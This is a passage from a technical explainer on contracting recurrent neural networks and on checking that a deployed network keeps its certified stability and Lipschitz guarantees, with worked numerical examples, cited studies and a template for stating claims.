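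A cleaner test is to generate data from a random REN and train a second REN of the same size and type on it. The second network can represent the first exactly, so with enough noise-free data, any remaining error comes from the optimization. Data from a system that contracts, but not in any fixed metric, would test the sufficient condition instead.

### When the constraint reduces the error

The constraint can also help. The walking experiment in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* used recordings of nine people who walked on flat ground, climbed stairs and stopped. Each person repeated this 11 times, and the last two trials served as the test set.

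For the participant whose results the paper shows in detail, the contracting networks had lower test errors than the unconstrained ones. They had lower training errors too, so better generalization can't explain the whole improvement.

On handwritten digits, the equilibrium network with a Lipschitz bound of 5 also made slightly fewer errors on the original images than the unconstrained one. Both results are consistent with a moderate constraint reducing overfitting.

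The best test of this is new data that differ from the training data in a controlled way. Revay and colleagues tested their 2020 model on a simulated chain of four masses with springs and dampers. The force in the training data had a standard deviation of 3 newtons, and the test forces were weaker or stronger. They report that their model generalized better than the LSTM. An engineer can do the same with a real machine by keeping the largest or smallest inputs out of the training set.

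### Fitting only the readout

The recurrent part does not always need training. Fitting only the readout of a random contracting REN, as in an echo state network, finds the best readout for that state update without backpropagation through time. With 75 states, 150 neurons, one input and three outputs, the readout has only 681 parameters.

The network remains contracting with any readout, but its output can become very sensitive to the input. Many random states behave alike, and least squares may combine them with large weights of opposite sign. Penalizing large weights reduces the sensitivity, and the sensitivity search shows whether the penalty was enough.

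With random dynamics, the effect of past inputs may also fade too fast. In a control example, Revay and colleagues randomly sampled a REN with 50 states and 500 neurons. By the estimate above, the eigenvalues of its $A$ matrix have magnitudes below about 0.3. A designer who needs longer memory has to deliberately include states that decay slowly.

In *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks*, Ravasio, Sbardi and colleagues (2026) also choose random contracting dynamics of the REN type and keep them fixed, but their state update receives the measured output as well as the input. After training, the model's own prediction replaces the measurement, so the readout weights can change the dynamics. This gives the method more freedom but removes the automatic guarantee of stability. For example, if a state has the coefficient 0.5 and receives the output with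 weight 1, a readout weight of 0.7 changes the coefficient to $0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2$, which is unstable.

Ravasio and colleagues therefore add a linear matrix inequality to the fitting problem, which remains convex. The inequality guarantees incremental input-to-state stability, meaning that two copies of the network converge under the same inputs and stay within a bounded distance of each other if their inputs differ by a bounded amount. The designer builds the physical knowledge into the readout by setting a weight to zero if two parts of the plant have no direct connection.

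They give two ways to fit the readout. The first adapts least squares to the extra constraints. The second assumes a known limit on the measurement noise, finds the readouts consistent with the data, samples some of them and keeps the one that performs best on validation data. Least squares can give biased weights here because noise in the measured output also enters the state, and the second method addresses this problem.

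One of the simulated plants used to test the approach consisted of two chemical reactors and a separator. The comparison model was a set of gated recurrent units (GRUs) connected in the same way as the parts of the plant. On a fit score where 100% is perfect, the new models averaged 84.0% with least squares and 85.2% with the noise-based method, compared with 75.4% for the GRUs. Fitting each part of the plant took 0.2 seconds with least squares and 13 seconds with the noise-based method, while training the GRUs took about 30 minutes.

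Much of the difference comes from one output, the liquid level in the separator, on which the GRUs scored only 26%. Without it, the least-squares model's lead shrinks from 8.6 points to 5.7. The experiment shows that fixed dynamics can be accurate, but it doesn't measure how the stability guarantee affects accuracy, because it used the version of the algorithm without the stability inequality.

The stability inequality was part of the other comparison, on a process that neutralizes acidity, and there the REN-type model did slightly worse:

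| Model with a stability constraint | Fit | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| REN with fitted readout | 92.1% | 1.1 seconds |
| GRU | 93.5% | About 50 minutes |
| LSTM | 93.9% | About 75 minutes |

All three models in this test had a stability constraint, so the result compares ways of obtaining stability but doesn't show how an unconstrained network would have performed. Ravasio and colleagues acknowledge that fixing most of the weights can reduce accuracy compared with training them all. The short training time partly compensates for this, since an engineer can try hundreds of random networks with different contraction rates in the time it takes to train one GRU.

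## Checking that the finished program has the guaranteed property

A contraction proof applies to a set of equations in real numbers. The program on the device rounds its results, may use a different activation, and often contains steps added after training. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show for neural networks in general that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still be wrong about the deployed program, whose output depends on the order and precision of its floating-point operations. They designed networks to exploit this dependence, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

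### Recomputing the certificate

Training code for a recurrent equilibrium network (REN) stores free parameters and computes the weights from them. *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl* (Barbara, Revay and colleagues, 2023) presents a Julia package that inverts a matrix $E$ in this step. The package's examples run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. If inverting $E$ magnifies relative errors 100,000-fold, the weights can be off by about 0.6%, which is enough to turn a coefficient of 0.999 into 1.005.

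The engineer should therefore export the weights exactly as the device will use them, together with the metric $P$ and the multipliers $\Lambda$. Independently written code can then check that $P$ and $\Lambda$ are positive definite and that the weights satisfy the condition that Revay and colleagues give for the explicit model:

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} P & -C_1^\top\Lambda \\ -\Lambda C_1 & 2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top\Lambda \end{bmatrix} - \begin{bmatrix} A^\top \\ B_1^\top \end{bmatrix} P \begin{bmatrix} A & B_1 \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

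The REN with one state and one neuron from the earlier example has $A = 8/15$, $B_1 = 4/15$, $C_1 = 0.5$, $D_{11} = 0$, $P = 2.25$ and $\Lambda = 1$. This gives

$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 1.61 & -0.82 \\ -0.82 & 1.84 \end{bmatrix},$$

whose smallest eigenvalue is about 0.90, so the network passes.

The size of this eigenvalue means little by itself, because multiplying $P$ and $\Lambda$ by 1,000 also multiplies the eigenvalue by 1,000. The eigenvalue has to exceed the rounding error of the check, which is roughly the number of rows times the relative precision times the norm of the matrices. With 75 states and 150 neurons, $S$ has 225 rows. If the norms are around 100, the error is about 0.001 in single precision and $3 \times 10^{-12}$ in double precision. A smallest eigenvalue of 0.0001 would therefore be convincing in double precision but not in single precision.

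The same code can recover the contraction rate if you replace the first $P$ in $S$ with $\alpha^2P$ and search for the smallest $\alpha$ that still passes. This also shows whether a rate setting was mistakenly applied to the squared distance instead of the distance. If the network fails the check with the exported $P$ and $\Lambda$, it may still be contracting, and a solver can look for another pair that works for the exported weights.

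### Checking the activation

The condition above covers only activations whose slopes lie between 0 and 1, which excludes two popular ones, SiLU and GELU. SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid of that input, and its slopes range from about $-0.10$ to 1.10. GELU uses the cumulative normal distribution instead of the sigmoid, and its slopes range from about $-0.13$ to 1.13.

Even this small excess can destroy contraction. The neuron $x(t+1) = s(0.95x(t) + u(t))$ contracts at a rate of 0.95 if $s$ is tanh or ReLU. With SiLU and the input held at 0.31, it has two stable equilibria, at about 0.77 and 5.88. The neuron goes to the lower one if it starts at 2 and to the upper one if it starts at 2.5, so the two trajectories never converge.

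An engineer who wants to keep SiLU can rewrite it as

$$s(v) = 1.2\,\tilde s(v) - 0.1v, \qquad \tilde s(v) = \frac{s(v) + 0.1v}{1.2}.$$

The slopes of $\tilde s$ lie between 0 and 1, and the linear term $-0.1v$ can move into the linear part of the model. If $D_{11} = 0$, this means replacing $A$ by $A - 0.1B_1C_1$ and $B_1$ by $1.2B_1$, then repeating the check.

Programs for small devices sometimes replace tanh with a lookup table, which can also be too steep. If the table's inputs are 0.01 apart and its outputs are rounded to multiples of 0.02, some of its steps have a slope of 2.

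### Checking what someone added later

| Addition | Effect on contraction |
|---|---|
| Fixed scaling or clipping of the inputs | None, although scaling changes the Lipschitz bound |
| Clipping the state | Harmless in a diagonal metric, but can increase distances in a full metric |
| Layer normalization of the state | Can magnify differences between small states a hundredfold or more |
| Skip connection around the state update | Can turn a rate of 0.9 into a growth factor of 1.9 |
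| One gate for the whole state, computed from the input, that keeps up to 99% of the old state | Slows a rate of 0.9 to 0.999 |
| Gate that depends on the state | Adds a new term to the difference between copies, so the old proof no longer applies |
| Quantized or pruned weights | Creates a different network, which needs its own check |

The effect of clipping depends on the metric because clipping changes each coordinate separately. In the full metric used earlier, with diagonal entries 1 and off-diagonal entries $-0.8$, the states $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ are 0.63 apart. Clipping every coordinate to the range from $-1$ to 1 changes the second state to $(1, 1)$, which increases the distance to 1. A step that multiplies distances by 0.85 is not enough to offset this increase.

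Quantization is most dangerous for states that decay slowly. A converter that stores weights as 8-bit multiples of $1/127$ rounds a coefficient of 0.997 to exactly 1, so a state that should decay slowly never decays. The 16-bit format bfloat16 also rounds 0.999 to 1. If the converted weights fail the check, the engineer can store the few coefficients close to 1 at higher precision, or round them towards zero and check again.

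### Checking the equilibrium solver

An acyclic REN needs no iterative solver, and the Julia package builds only acyclic ones. A REN with a full $D_{11}$ does need a solver, which stops when its estimate $\hat w$ nearly satisfies $w = s(D_{11}w + b)$. The remaining mismatch, called the residual, can be much smaller than the error in $\hat w$. For one neuron whose activation has slope $d$ between the estimate and the exact answer, the error is the residual divided by $1 - dD_{11}$. With $D_{11} = 0.99$ and $d = 1$, a residual of 0.0001 means an error of 0.01.

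That error enters the state at every step. If $B_1 = 1$ and the state contracts at a rate of 0.99, the accumulated error can reach $0.01/(1 - 0.99) = 1$. The engineer should calculate the tolerance from the acceptable error in the state, and log the largest residual on real data, because a cap on iterations can stop the solver before it reaches the tolerance.

Some programs save time by starting the solver from the previous step's answer. That answer then becomes extra state, which the contraction proof doesn't cover. Two copies of the program with the same $x$ and the same input can then compute slightly different values of $\hat w$.

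### Checking the time step

As with the earlier assemblies of small networks, a model that contracts as a differential equation may not contract when a program simulates it in steps. For example, the solutions of $\dot x = -10x$ converge quickly. An Euler step of length $\delta$ multiplies the state, and therefore the difference between two simulated solutions, by $1 - 10\delta$. The solutions converge if every step is shorter than 0.2, but a step of 0.25 multiplies their difference by $-1.5$ and moves them apart. A program that matches its steps to the time between measurements can exceed the 0.2 limit when a measurement goes missing. If its usual step is 0.15, each step halves the distance between the solutions, but a missing measurement makes the next step 0.3, which doubles the distance.

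*Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition under which Euler steps still bring states together for equations of the form $\dot z = \kappa g(z, o)$, where $o$ is the measurement and $\kappa$ sets the speed. Suppose $g$ pulls any two states together at a rate of at least 1 and has a Lipschitz constant $L$ with respect to the state. If $\kappa\delta L^2 \le 1$, an Euler step of size $\delta$ multiplies the distance between two states by at most $1 - \kappa\delta/2$. For $\dot x = -10x$, this allows steps up to 0.1, half the true limit.

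The program may also use a different discretization from the one in the proof. In *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, Humphries and Midgley (2026) first prove a bound for an exact discretization of the sequence model Mamba. Mamba's released code uses a different update, and they need an upper limit on the time step to extend the bound to that update.

### How contraction limits rounding errors

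Contraction also limits how much small errors can accumulate. Let $e$ be the largest error that rounding adds to the state in one step, measured in the contraction metric. The total error never exceeds $e/(1-\alpha)$, by the same argument that limited the gain from input to state. With $e = 10^{-6}$ and $\alpha = 0.99$, the error stays below 0.0001 however long the program runs. In a recurrence that multiplies differences by 1.01 at each step, the same rounding errors can add up to about 2 after 1,000 steps. If the engineer measures both errors in ordinary length, the bound becomes $Ke/(1-\alpha)$, where $K$ is the overshoot that comes from the metric. Andrieu and colleagues use the same argument to show that the error of an Euler simulation doesn't grow with the number of steps.

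The bound is useful only if $e$ is small, which depends on the calculation inside a step. In single precision, $(10^8 + x) - 10^8$ gives 0 for any $x$ between $-4$ and 4, while $x + (10^8 - 10^8)$ gives $x$. A network with huge weights that cancel can therefore lose its signal within one step. An engineer can estimate $e$ by running single steps from the same recorded states in the deployed precision and in double precision, then taking the largest difference. A guaranteed value requires interval arithmetic, which computes an upper and a lower limit for every result.

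Rounding can also keep two copies from becoming identical. Suppose a program computes $x(t+1) = 0.9x(t)$ and rounds the result to a multiple of 0.01. A copy that starts at 0.04 gets 0.036, which rounds back to 0.04, and a copy that starts at $-0.04$ stays there too. They remain 0.08 apart, which is within the limit of $2e/(1-\alpha) = 0.1$ for $\alpha = 0.9$ and $e = 0.005$.

A final test on the device can start two copies of the network in very different states, feed them the same recorded inputs, and measure the distance between their states. That distance should shrink at least as fast as the certificate guarantees until it is small enough to be explained by rounding error. If it doesn't, there is a mistake somewhere in the chain from proof to device. A successful run covers only the inputs used.

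### The Contracting GRU

Andrieu and colleagues built a network they call a Contracting GRU, which shows how easily a reader can misjudge a certificate. It corrects a mobile robot's estimate of its own position, using recordings of 27 km of driving in four buildings. Each of its two layers computes

$$z(t+1) = z(t) + \tfrac13\left(-2.5\,z(t) + r(t) \circ n(t)\right),$$

where the gate $r$ is a sigmoid function and the candidate $n$ a tanh function of the layer's state and input. Their recurrent weight matrices, $W_r$ and $W_n$, have norms of at most 1.

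The expression in the large brackets has a Jacobian $J$ with respect to the state. The appendix derives

$$J + J^\top \preceq \left(-2 \cdot 2.5 + 2\|W_n\| + \tfrac12\|W_r\|\right)I \preceq -2.5\,I$$

and calls this a bound on the symmetric part. It then reports a measured average of $-2.18$ for the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part in the first layer. Since $-2.18$ is greater than $-2.5$, the trained network seems to violate its own guarantee. But the measurement uses the other common definition of the symmetric part, $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$, as the appendix points out. The bound for that matrix is $-1.25$.

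| Largest eigenvalue of | Required by the theory | Guaranteed | Measured average, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J + J^\top$ | at most $-2$ | at most $-2.5$ | $-4.36$ |
| $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$ | at most $-1$ | at most $-1.25$ | $-2.18$ |

The measurements agree with the guarantee. The worst of 26,888 time steps gave $-2.16$, well below the guaranteed bound of $-1.25$. The measurements cover only the states the network visited on eight validation trajectories, whereas the bound holds for every state and input.

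All these numbers describe the continuous-time equation, but the program takes steps of one third of a second. Andrieu and colleagues cite their small-step condition to justify this step size, but the network doesn't meet it. With $\kappa\delta = 1/3$, the condition requires $L$ to be at most 1.73, but the measured eigenvalues imply that $L$ is at least 2.16.

A direct calculation still proves contraction. One step keeps $1 - 2.5/3 = 1/6$ of the old difference, and the term $r \circ n$ adds at most $(1 + \tfrac14)/3 = 5/12$ of it. Each layer therefore contracts at a rate of at most $7/12$, or about 0.58, with an overshoot of 1 when its inputs are the same in both copies. The second layer receives the first layer's state and sends nothing back, so the two-layer network also contracts. The calculation gives a rate below 1 as long as both weight norms are below 2. This leaves plenty of room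 for error in spectral normalization, the method that limits the norms, which usually estimates them iteratively and can slightly miss its target.

Outsiders could not repeat the check on the actual weights when the paper was submitted, because the code and robot data were not public. The paper also reports that an ordinary GRU learned to contract on this task, based on 20 pairs of copies that converged. These 20 trials cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the network forgets its starting state under any input.

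### Machine-checked and exact proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle/HOL checks every step of a mathematical proof by computer. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, a tutorial on Lean for system identification (2026), formalizes a lemma from a standard textbook and shows that the printed proof exchanges two infinite sums without justifying the step. The lemma needs either a stronger assumption about the noise or a weaker conclusion.

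No one appears to have published a machine-checked proof that a particular trained recurrent network contracts, but some of what such a proof would need already exists. Doll and Shames prove general stability theorems, including a small-gain theorem, in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026). *TorchLean* (2026) formalizes neural networks in Lean and outlines a stability check that divides a region into boxes and uses numerical bounds for each box. Humphries and Midgley checked some of their supporting results for selective models in Isabelle/HOL, but not their main theorem or the code that computes their bounds.

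*Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2025) gives a Lean proof that certain Hopfield networks, a type of recurrent network, always settle. The proof relies on the network having finitely many states and on each update never raising an energy function. Such a network can have several resting states, so the proof does not establish contraction.

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) is the closest work with rigorous arithmetic. It checks contraction metrics for continuous-time systems without inputs, on a bounded region. It evaluates the contraction condition on a grid of points and requires a margin large enough to cover the gaps between them. It treats the stored parameters as exact numbers, computes polynomial coefficients as exact fractions, and rounds all other bounds in the unfavourable direction. Passing the check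 therefore proves that the condition holds throughout the region, but a valid metric can still fail if the grid is too coarse.

An exact check is practical for a REN because a single matrix inequality covers all states and inputs. Checking a grid of states would be impractical for a large network, since 75 states with 100 points per axis would need $10^{150}$ points. Every finite floating-point weight is a fraction, and the engineer can round $P$ and $\Lambda$ to fractions too, since any pair that satisfies the inequality will do. Gaussian elimination in exact arithmetic then shows whether $S$ is positive definite, which is true if and only if all the pivots (the diagonal entries that remain during elimination) are positive. For the small example, the pivots are 1.61 and about 1.42. The same test can verify $P$. Together, these checks prove the property for the exported weights in exact arithmetic,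 and the bound $e/(1-\alpha)$ limits the effect of rounding while the program runs.

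## Stating what the guarantee does and does not cover

Once the exported weights have passed their check, an engineer can calculate how large the network's states can become, however long it runs, using only the metric, the contraction rate and the range of the inputs. But contraction does not make a network accurate or safe, so claims about the guarantee have to be worded carefully.

### A ball that contains the states

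Measure length in the metric $P$, in which every step brings two copies of the network closer together. If one copy is at $x$, the other is at zero and both receive the input $u$, then

$$\|f(x,u) - f(0,u)\|_P \le \alpha\|x\|_P.$$

Let $b$ be the largest value of $\|f(0,u)\|_P$ over all permitted inputs. It follows that

$$\|x(t+1)\|_P \le \alpha\|x(t)\|_P + b.$$

Let $R = b/(1-\alpha)$. If the state has length $R$ or less, the next state has length at most $\alpha R + b$, which equals $R$. A state inside the ball of radius $R$ therefore never leaves it. If the state starts outside, the amount by which its length exceeds $R$ falls to at most $\alpha$ times its previous value at each step. The state may never reach the ball, but it enters any slightly larger ball after finitely many steps.

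The earlier REN with one state and one neuron contracts at a rate of 2/3. Suppose its biases are zero and an input between $-1$ and 1 is added directly to the state. Then $b = 1$ and $R = 3$. With ReLU and the input held at 1, the state converges to exactly 3, so the radius can't be smaller. On the negative side, the state can't go below about $-2.14$.

The ball can be centred away from zero. In $x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)$ with inputs between 4 and 6, a ball around zero has radius 60. The state 50 is the equilibrium for an input of 5, and one step from there changes the state by at most 1. A ball around 50 therefore needs a radius of only 10, which gives the exact range from 40 to 60. In a network with many states, a ball of radius $R$ around zero limits the magnitude of coordinate $i$ to at most $R\sqrt{(P^{-1})_{ii}}$.

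Andrieu and colleagues prove the same kind of result for estimators in continuous time. Their latent equation is $\dot z = \kappa g(z,o)$, where $o$ is the measurement, and they use a ball whose radius is at least twice the largest value of $|g(0,o)|$. Half that radius would be enough for exact measurements, and the rest allows for noise.

They also point out that a network with bounded activations needs to contract only inside the ball where those activations keep its states. For example, tanh activations keep the states of $m$ neurons within a ball of radius slightly above $\sqrt m$, whatever the weights are. Such a guarantee covers only starting states inside the ball.

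### What the ball does for a verifier

The ball is an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and carries over from each step to the next. A verifier can therefore prove something about every step by checking a single step. The main alternative is to copy the network once for every time step and verify the result as one large feedforward network (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020, *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*). With 100 memory units and 1,000 steps, this adds 99,900 neurons, and the worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

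Finding a suitable invariant automatically is typically undecidable, so Jacoby and colleagues search only for invariants of a fixed form, which bound each memory unit as a function of time. Their toy network computes $v(t) = \max(0, v(t-1) + u(t))$ from inputs between $-3$ and 3. Its output rises by at most 3 per step, which proves that it stays below 16 for five steps, but it can reach 18 at the sixth. If the network kept only 80% of its old value at each step, it would be contracting, with $R = 3/(1-0.8) = 15$, and its output would stay below 16 on sequences of any length.

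An engineer can check a property of a larger network's output by giving a feedforward verifier the permitted inputs and the limits on each coordinate of the state. The verifier then has to analyse only one step. A violation it finds may be a false alarm, because the limits usually allow states that the network never reaches.

### Errors that wash out

Since all copies with the same inputs converge, the error from a wrong starting state fades. With $\alpha = 0.95$, an overshoot of 10 and an initial error of 5, the error is below 0.01 after 167 steps. The same calculation applies after a temporary sensor fault, or after a memory fault that changes the state once. It doesn't apply if the fault changes a weight, because the program then runs a different network. It also doesn't apply if the state becomes "not a number", the value computers store for an undefined result, which usually persists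 until something resets the state.

The radius $R$ is also the starting distance in the earlier memory horizon calculation, and *Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2019) uses it this way. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $R = 10$, the last 66 inputs determine the state to within 0.01.

### Stable, but wrong or unsafe

Contraction and Lipschitz guarantees do not cover accuracy. A network whose weights are all zero contracts perfectly and has a Lipschitz bound of 0, but its output is constant, so it is useless for almost any task. Accuracy has to come from training, and Manchester and colleagues say that one "hopes" the data are representative.

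Stable outputs can also be dangerous. A contracting controller for a drug pump could settle at twice the maximum safe dose, and contraction would then bring it to that overdose from every starting state. The ball may limit the dose, but this helps only if that limit is below the safe maximum. A designer can also clip the output, which enforces the maximum without weakening either guarantee. Neither measure ensures that a dose below the maximum is right for the patient.

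A model's stability also doesn't show that the real system is stable. Suppose a chemical reactor's temperature deviates from its operating point by $x(t)$, and this deviation grows by 2% at each step, so that $x(t+1) = 1.02x(t)$. An engineer fits the contracting model $x(t+1) = 0.99x(t)$ to recordings in which the deviation never exceeds 0.1 degrees. The model's one-step errors are at most 0.003 degrees, too small for most thermometers to detect. Over 300 steps, however, an initial deviation of 0.1 degrees grows to 38 degrees in the reactor, while the model predicts that it will shrink to 0.005 degrees.

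Every contracting REN has a finite Lipschitz bound, but the bound may also be too large to be useful. If a thermometer has errors of 0.1 degrees and $\gamma$ is 1,000, the bound allows typical output errors of 100 degrees. Known bounds for blocks of the sequence model Mamba can be similarly loose.

### When a contracting estimator is also correct

Contraction is enough to make all copies of an observer agree on a system's state, but they could all agree on a wrong estimate. Manchester (2017), in *Contracting Nonlinear Observers*, adds a second condition, called correctness. If the system follows $x(t+1) = f_m(x,u)$ and the sensors measure $y = g_m(x,u)$, then the observer's update $f_o$ must satisfy

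$$f_o(x, u, g_m(x,u)) = f_m(x,u) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } u.$$

If an observer's estimate starts at the true state, it keeps matching it as the state changes. Contraction makes every other estimate converge to that one, and therefore to the true state.

A contracting observer can track a system even if the system itself is unstable. For the reactor above, with the deviation measured exactly, the observer $\hat x(t+1) = 0.5\hat x(t) + 0.52y(t)$ is correct because $0.5 + 0.52 = 1.02$, the reactor's growth factor, and it halves its estimation error at every step. The model that failed received no measurements after the start.

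A classical observer predicts the next state with a model and corrects the prediction in proportion to the difference between the predicted and actual measurements. It is correct by design, because the correction is zero when the estimate is right, but proving that it converges can be hard. A REN observer always contracts, but training makes it only approximately correct.

Revay and colleagues therefore bound the effect of the remaining error. Let $\rho$ be the largest one-step error,

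$$|f_o(x,u,g_m(x,u)) - f_m(x,u)| \le \rho,$$

over all states and inputs that can occur. If there is no noise, the estimation error eventually satisfies

$$|\hat x(t) - x(t)| \le \frac{2\rho}{1-\alpha_2}\sqrt{\mathrm{cond}(P)},$$

where $\mathrm{cond}(P)$ is the ratio of the metric's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and $\alpha_2$ is the square of the contraction rate $\alpha$.

With $\rho = 0.01$, $\alpha_2 = 0.95$ and a condition number of 100, the bound is

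$$\frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05} \times 10 = 4,$$

which is 400 times the one-step error. If the states range from $-1$ to 1, such a bound is useless, although a one-step error of 0.01 looks good.

The paper's proof omits two terms from the expansion of the squared distance, but the earlier argument about accumulated rounding errors confirms the result. If $\rho$ is the error added at each step, that argument gives an eventual limit of $\frac{\rho}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\mathrm{cond}(P)}$. In the example, $\alpha = \sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.975$, and the limit is about 3.95, slightly below the published bound.

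### Why the one-step error must be small everywhere

The theorem uses the one-step error at the system's true state. The system can visit any state in its operating region, so $\rho$ has to bound that error over the whole region, not only on the recorded data. The guarantee still holds if the observer's estimate leaves the region, because contraction holds everywhere.

A low training loss doesn't provide such a bound. If the mean squared error over 100,000 samples is 0.0001, the typical error is 0.01, but one sample could have an error as large as 3.2. States between the samples could have even larger errors.

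If the one-step error can't change faster than a known rate, a dense grid of samples does bound the error between them. *Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* (2026) uses 50,000 training points for each of two systems with two state variables. For one system, the points cover a 5 by 7 rectangle chosen to contain every evaluation trajectory. If they formed a square grid, no point in the rectangle would be more than about 0.019 from a training point. If the error also changed by at most 1 per unit of distance, $\rho$ would exceed the largest sampled error by at most 0.019. Like the grid checks of contraction metrics, this becomes impractical with many state variables. With 51, even two points per axis would make about two quadrillion points.

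Revay and colleagues tested their method on a system of that size, a simulated reaction–diffusion process on a line with 51 grid points. The observer received the value at the boundary and one measurement from the centre. They trained an acyclic REN with 51 states and 200 neurons on one-step errors from a simulation of 100,000 steps. In the test, the process started at 1 everywhere and the observer's estimate started at 0. The error quickly fell to near zero. They report neither $\rho$ nor the contraction rate, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for this observer.

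For comparison, they also simulated the process from the wrong starting state without measurements, and it didn't converge to the true state. They took this as a sign that the process isn't contracting. But in the equation they print, diffusion shrinks the difference between two solutions with the same boundary values at a rate of at least $\pi^2 \approx 9.9$ per unit of time, and the reaction can enlarge it at a rate of at most 0.125, so the two simulations should converge. The program may have used other coefficients or too large a time step, or the run may have been too short. The experiment shows that the observer works on this simulation, but it is weak evidence that such an observer can track a system that doesn't contract.

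### Missing information and noise

Some systems can't have an observer that is both contracting and correct. Suppose one state is a constant between $-1$ and 1 that doesn't affect the measurements. Two copies of the system that differ only in this state, with values $-1$ and 1, produce the same measurements, so a contracting observer converges to the same estimate for both and must be wrong by at least 1 for one of them. For this state, the update $\hat x(t+1) = 0.95\hat x(t)$ has a one-step error of at most 0.05, but its estimate goes to zero whatever the true value is.

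Gokhale and colleagues give a version of this limit for observers that are recurrent networks. Such a network can pass their test for being a contracting observer of a given system only if a linear condition called detectability holds. Detectability means that every part of the linear model that doesn't die out by itself affects the measurements.

Andrieu and colleagues must assume more to guarantee that their estimator can recover the state. The measurement and its first $\ell$ time derivatives must determine the state. The estimator needs an accurate decoder and at least $p(\ell+1)$ latent states for $p$ measurements, and it must satisfy a rank condition, which almost all linear systems do. One of their simulations estimates an unknown parameter of an oscillator from a single measurement. There $\ell = 3$, so the theory requires at least four latent states.

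Noise and errors in the system model add to the one-step error. If the model's predicted next state is off by at most $\mu$, and noise changes the observer's next estimate by at most $\nu$, then $\rho$ in the bound becomes $\rho + \mu + \nu$. *Unsupervised Physics-Informed Neural Network-based Nonlinear Observer design for autonomous systems* (2024) proves a related bound in continuous time and concludes that faster contraction reduces the effect of noise and approximation errors.

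That conclusion doesn't hold for every kind of noise, because a faster observer often has to weight its measurements more heavily. For the reactor, all observers of the form $\hat x(t+1) = a\hat x(t) + (1.02-a)y(t)$ are correct. Reducing $a$ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the observer contract faster and lowers the estimation error caused by a constant measurement error of 1 from 1.2 to 1.04. But if the measurement errors are independent from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the estimation error rises from 0.28 to 0.60.

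Andrieu and colleagues find a similar trade-off. The influence of their estimator's starting state decays at a rate proportional to a gain $\kappa$, but their bound on the effect of persistent noise grows in proportion to $\kappa^\ell$. With $\ell = 3$, doubling the gain makes that bound eight times larger.

### Reading a Lipschitz bound

Suppose a sensor error changes the input by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps. The norm of this change over the whole sequence is $0.05\sqrt{1000} \approx 1.58$. With $\gamma = 10$, the norm of the output change can be as large as 15.8. That could be a change of 0.5 at every step, but the bound also allows a change of 15.8 at one step and none at the others.

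For a sensor error of 0.05, the bound therefore limits the root-mean-square change in the output over the sequence to 0.5, but it doesn't guarantee that each output changes by at most 0.5. The limit at a single step grows with how long the error has lasted, because only input changes up to that step count. It is 0.5 at the first step, 5 at the hundredth and 500 at the millionth. An engineer who needs a limit that doesn't grow with time can use the earlier limit of $L/(1-\alpha)$ on the gain from input to state. If no input changes by more than $d$, the state difference never exceeds $Ld/(1-\alpha)$ in the metric.

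The total norm can also make an attack look larger than it is. In the F-16 experiment, an input change with a total norm of 0.05 would be less than 0.0016 per step if it were spread evenly over a sequence of 1,024 steps. A constant error of 0.05 per step would have a total norm 32 times as large.

If the two copies start in different states, the general definition used by Revay and colleagues adds a term to the bound:

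$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}|\Delta y(t)|^2 \le \gamma^2\sum_{t=0}^{T}|\Delta u(t)|^2 + \gamma\,\|\Delta x(0)\|_P^2.$$

Here $P$ is the metric from the certificate for $\gamma$. Because of the extra term, two copies can produce different outputs from identical inputs.

### A template for an accurate claim

Jacoby and colleagues define a verification question by a condition on the inputs, the network, a condition on the outputs and the number of steps. A claim about a contracting network needs a few more details. The table gives them for the one-state REN with ReLU, zero biases, an input added directly to the state, and the state as its output.

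| Part of the claim | Entry for the example | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Contraction, a ball that contains the states, and a Lipschitz bound | Writing only "stable" or "robust" |
| Norm | Absolute value for the state, whole-sequence norm for inputs and outputs | Reading $\gamma$ as a limit for each step |
| Constants | $\alpha = 0.67$, $K = 1$, $R = 3.04$, $\gamma = 3.04$ | Giving the rate without the overshoot, or the rate for the squared distance |
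| Input set | All real inputs for contraction and $\gamma$, inputs between $-1$ and 1 for the ball | Claiming all inputs after testing only some |
| Arithmetic | Exact arithmetic with the exported weights | Applying the proof to a rounded or converted program without a further check |
| Assumptions | Same inputs for contraction, same starting state for $\gamma$, no path from the output back to the input | Leaving out feedback, which can destroy the guarantee |

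The constants are slightly larger than the exact values of 2/3 and 3, because the matrix inequality proves a rate of about 0.668 and the table rounds upwards. In words, the claim could read:

The exported network has the following properties in exact arithmetic, assuming that its outputs do not affect its inputs. If two copies receive the same real-valued inputs, each step multiplies the distance between their states by at most 0.67. If the inputs stay between −1 and 1, a state that starts between −3.04 and 3.04 stays in that range. If two copies start in the same state, the norm of their output difference over any number of steps is at most 3.04 times the norm of their input difference.

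The claim should also state whether each number comes from a proof or from measurements. Miller and Hardt found that networks without a stability guarantee often behave stably on the data they were trained to handle, but this doesn't rule out unstable behaviour on other inputs.

Accuracy needs a separate claim, such as the average error on a named test set. For an observer, the engineer should also give $\rho$, along with the region where it holds and the method used to establish it. If $\rho$ is only the largest error in a sample, the resulting limit on the estimation error is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

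## Using a contracting network inside a feedback loop

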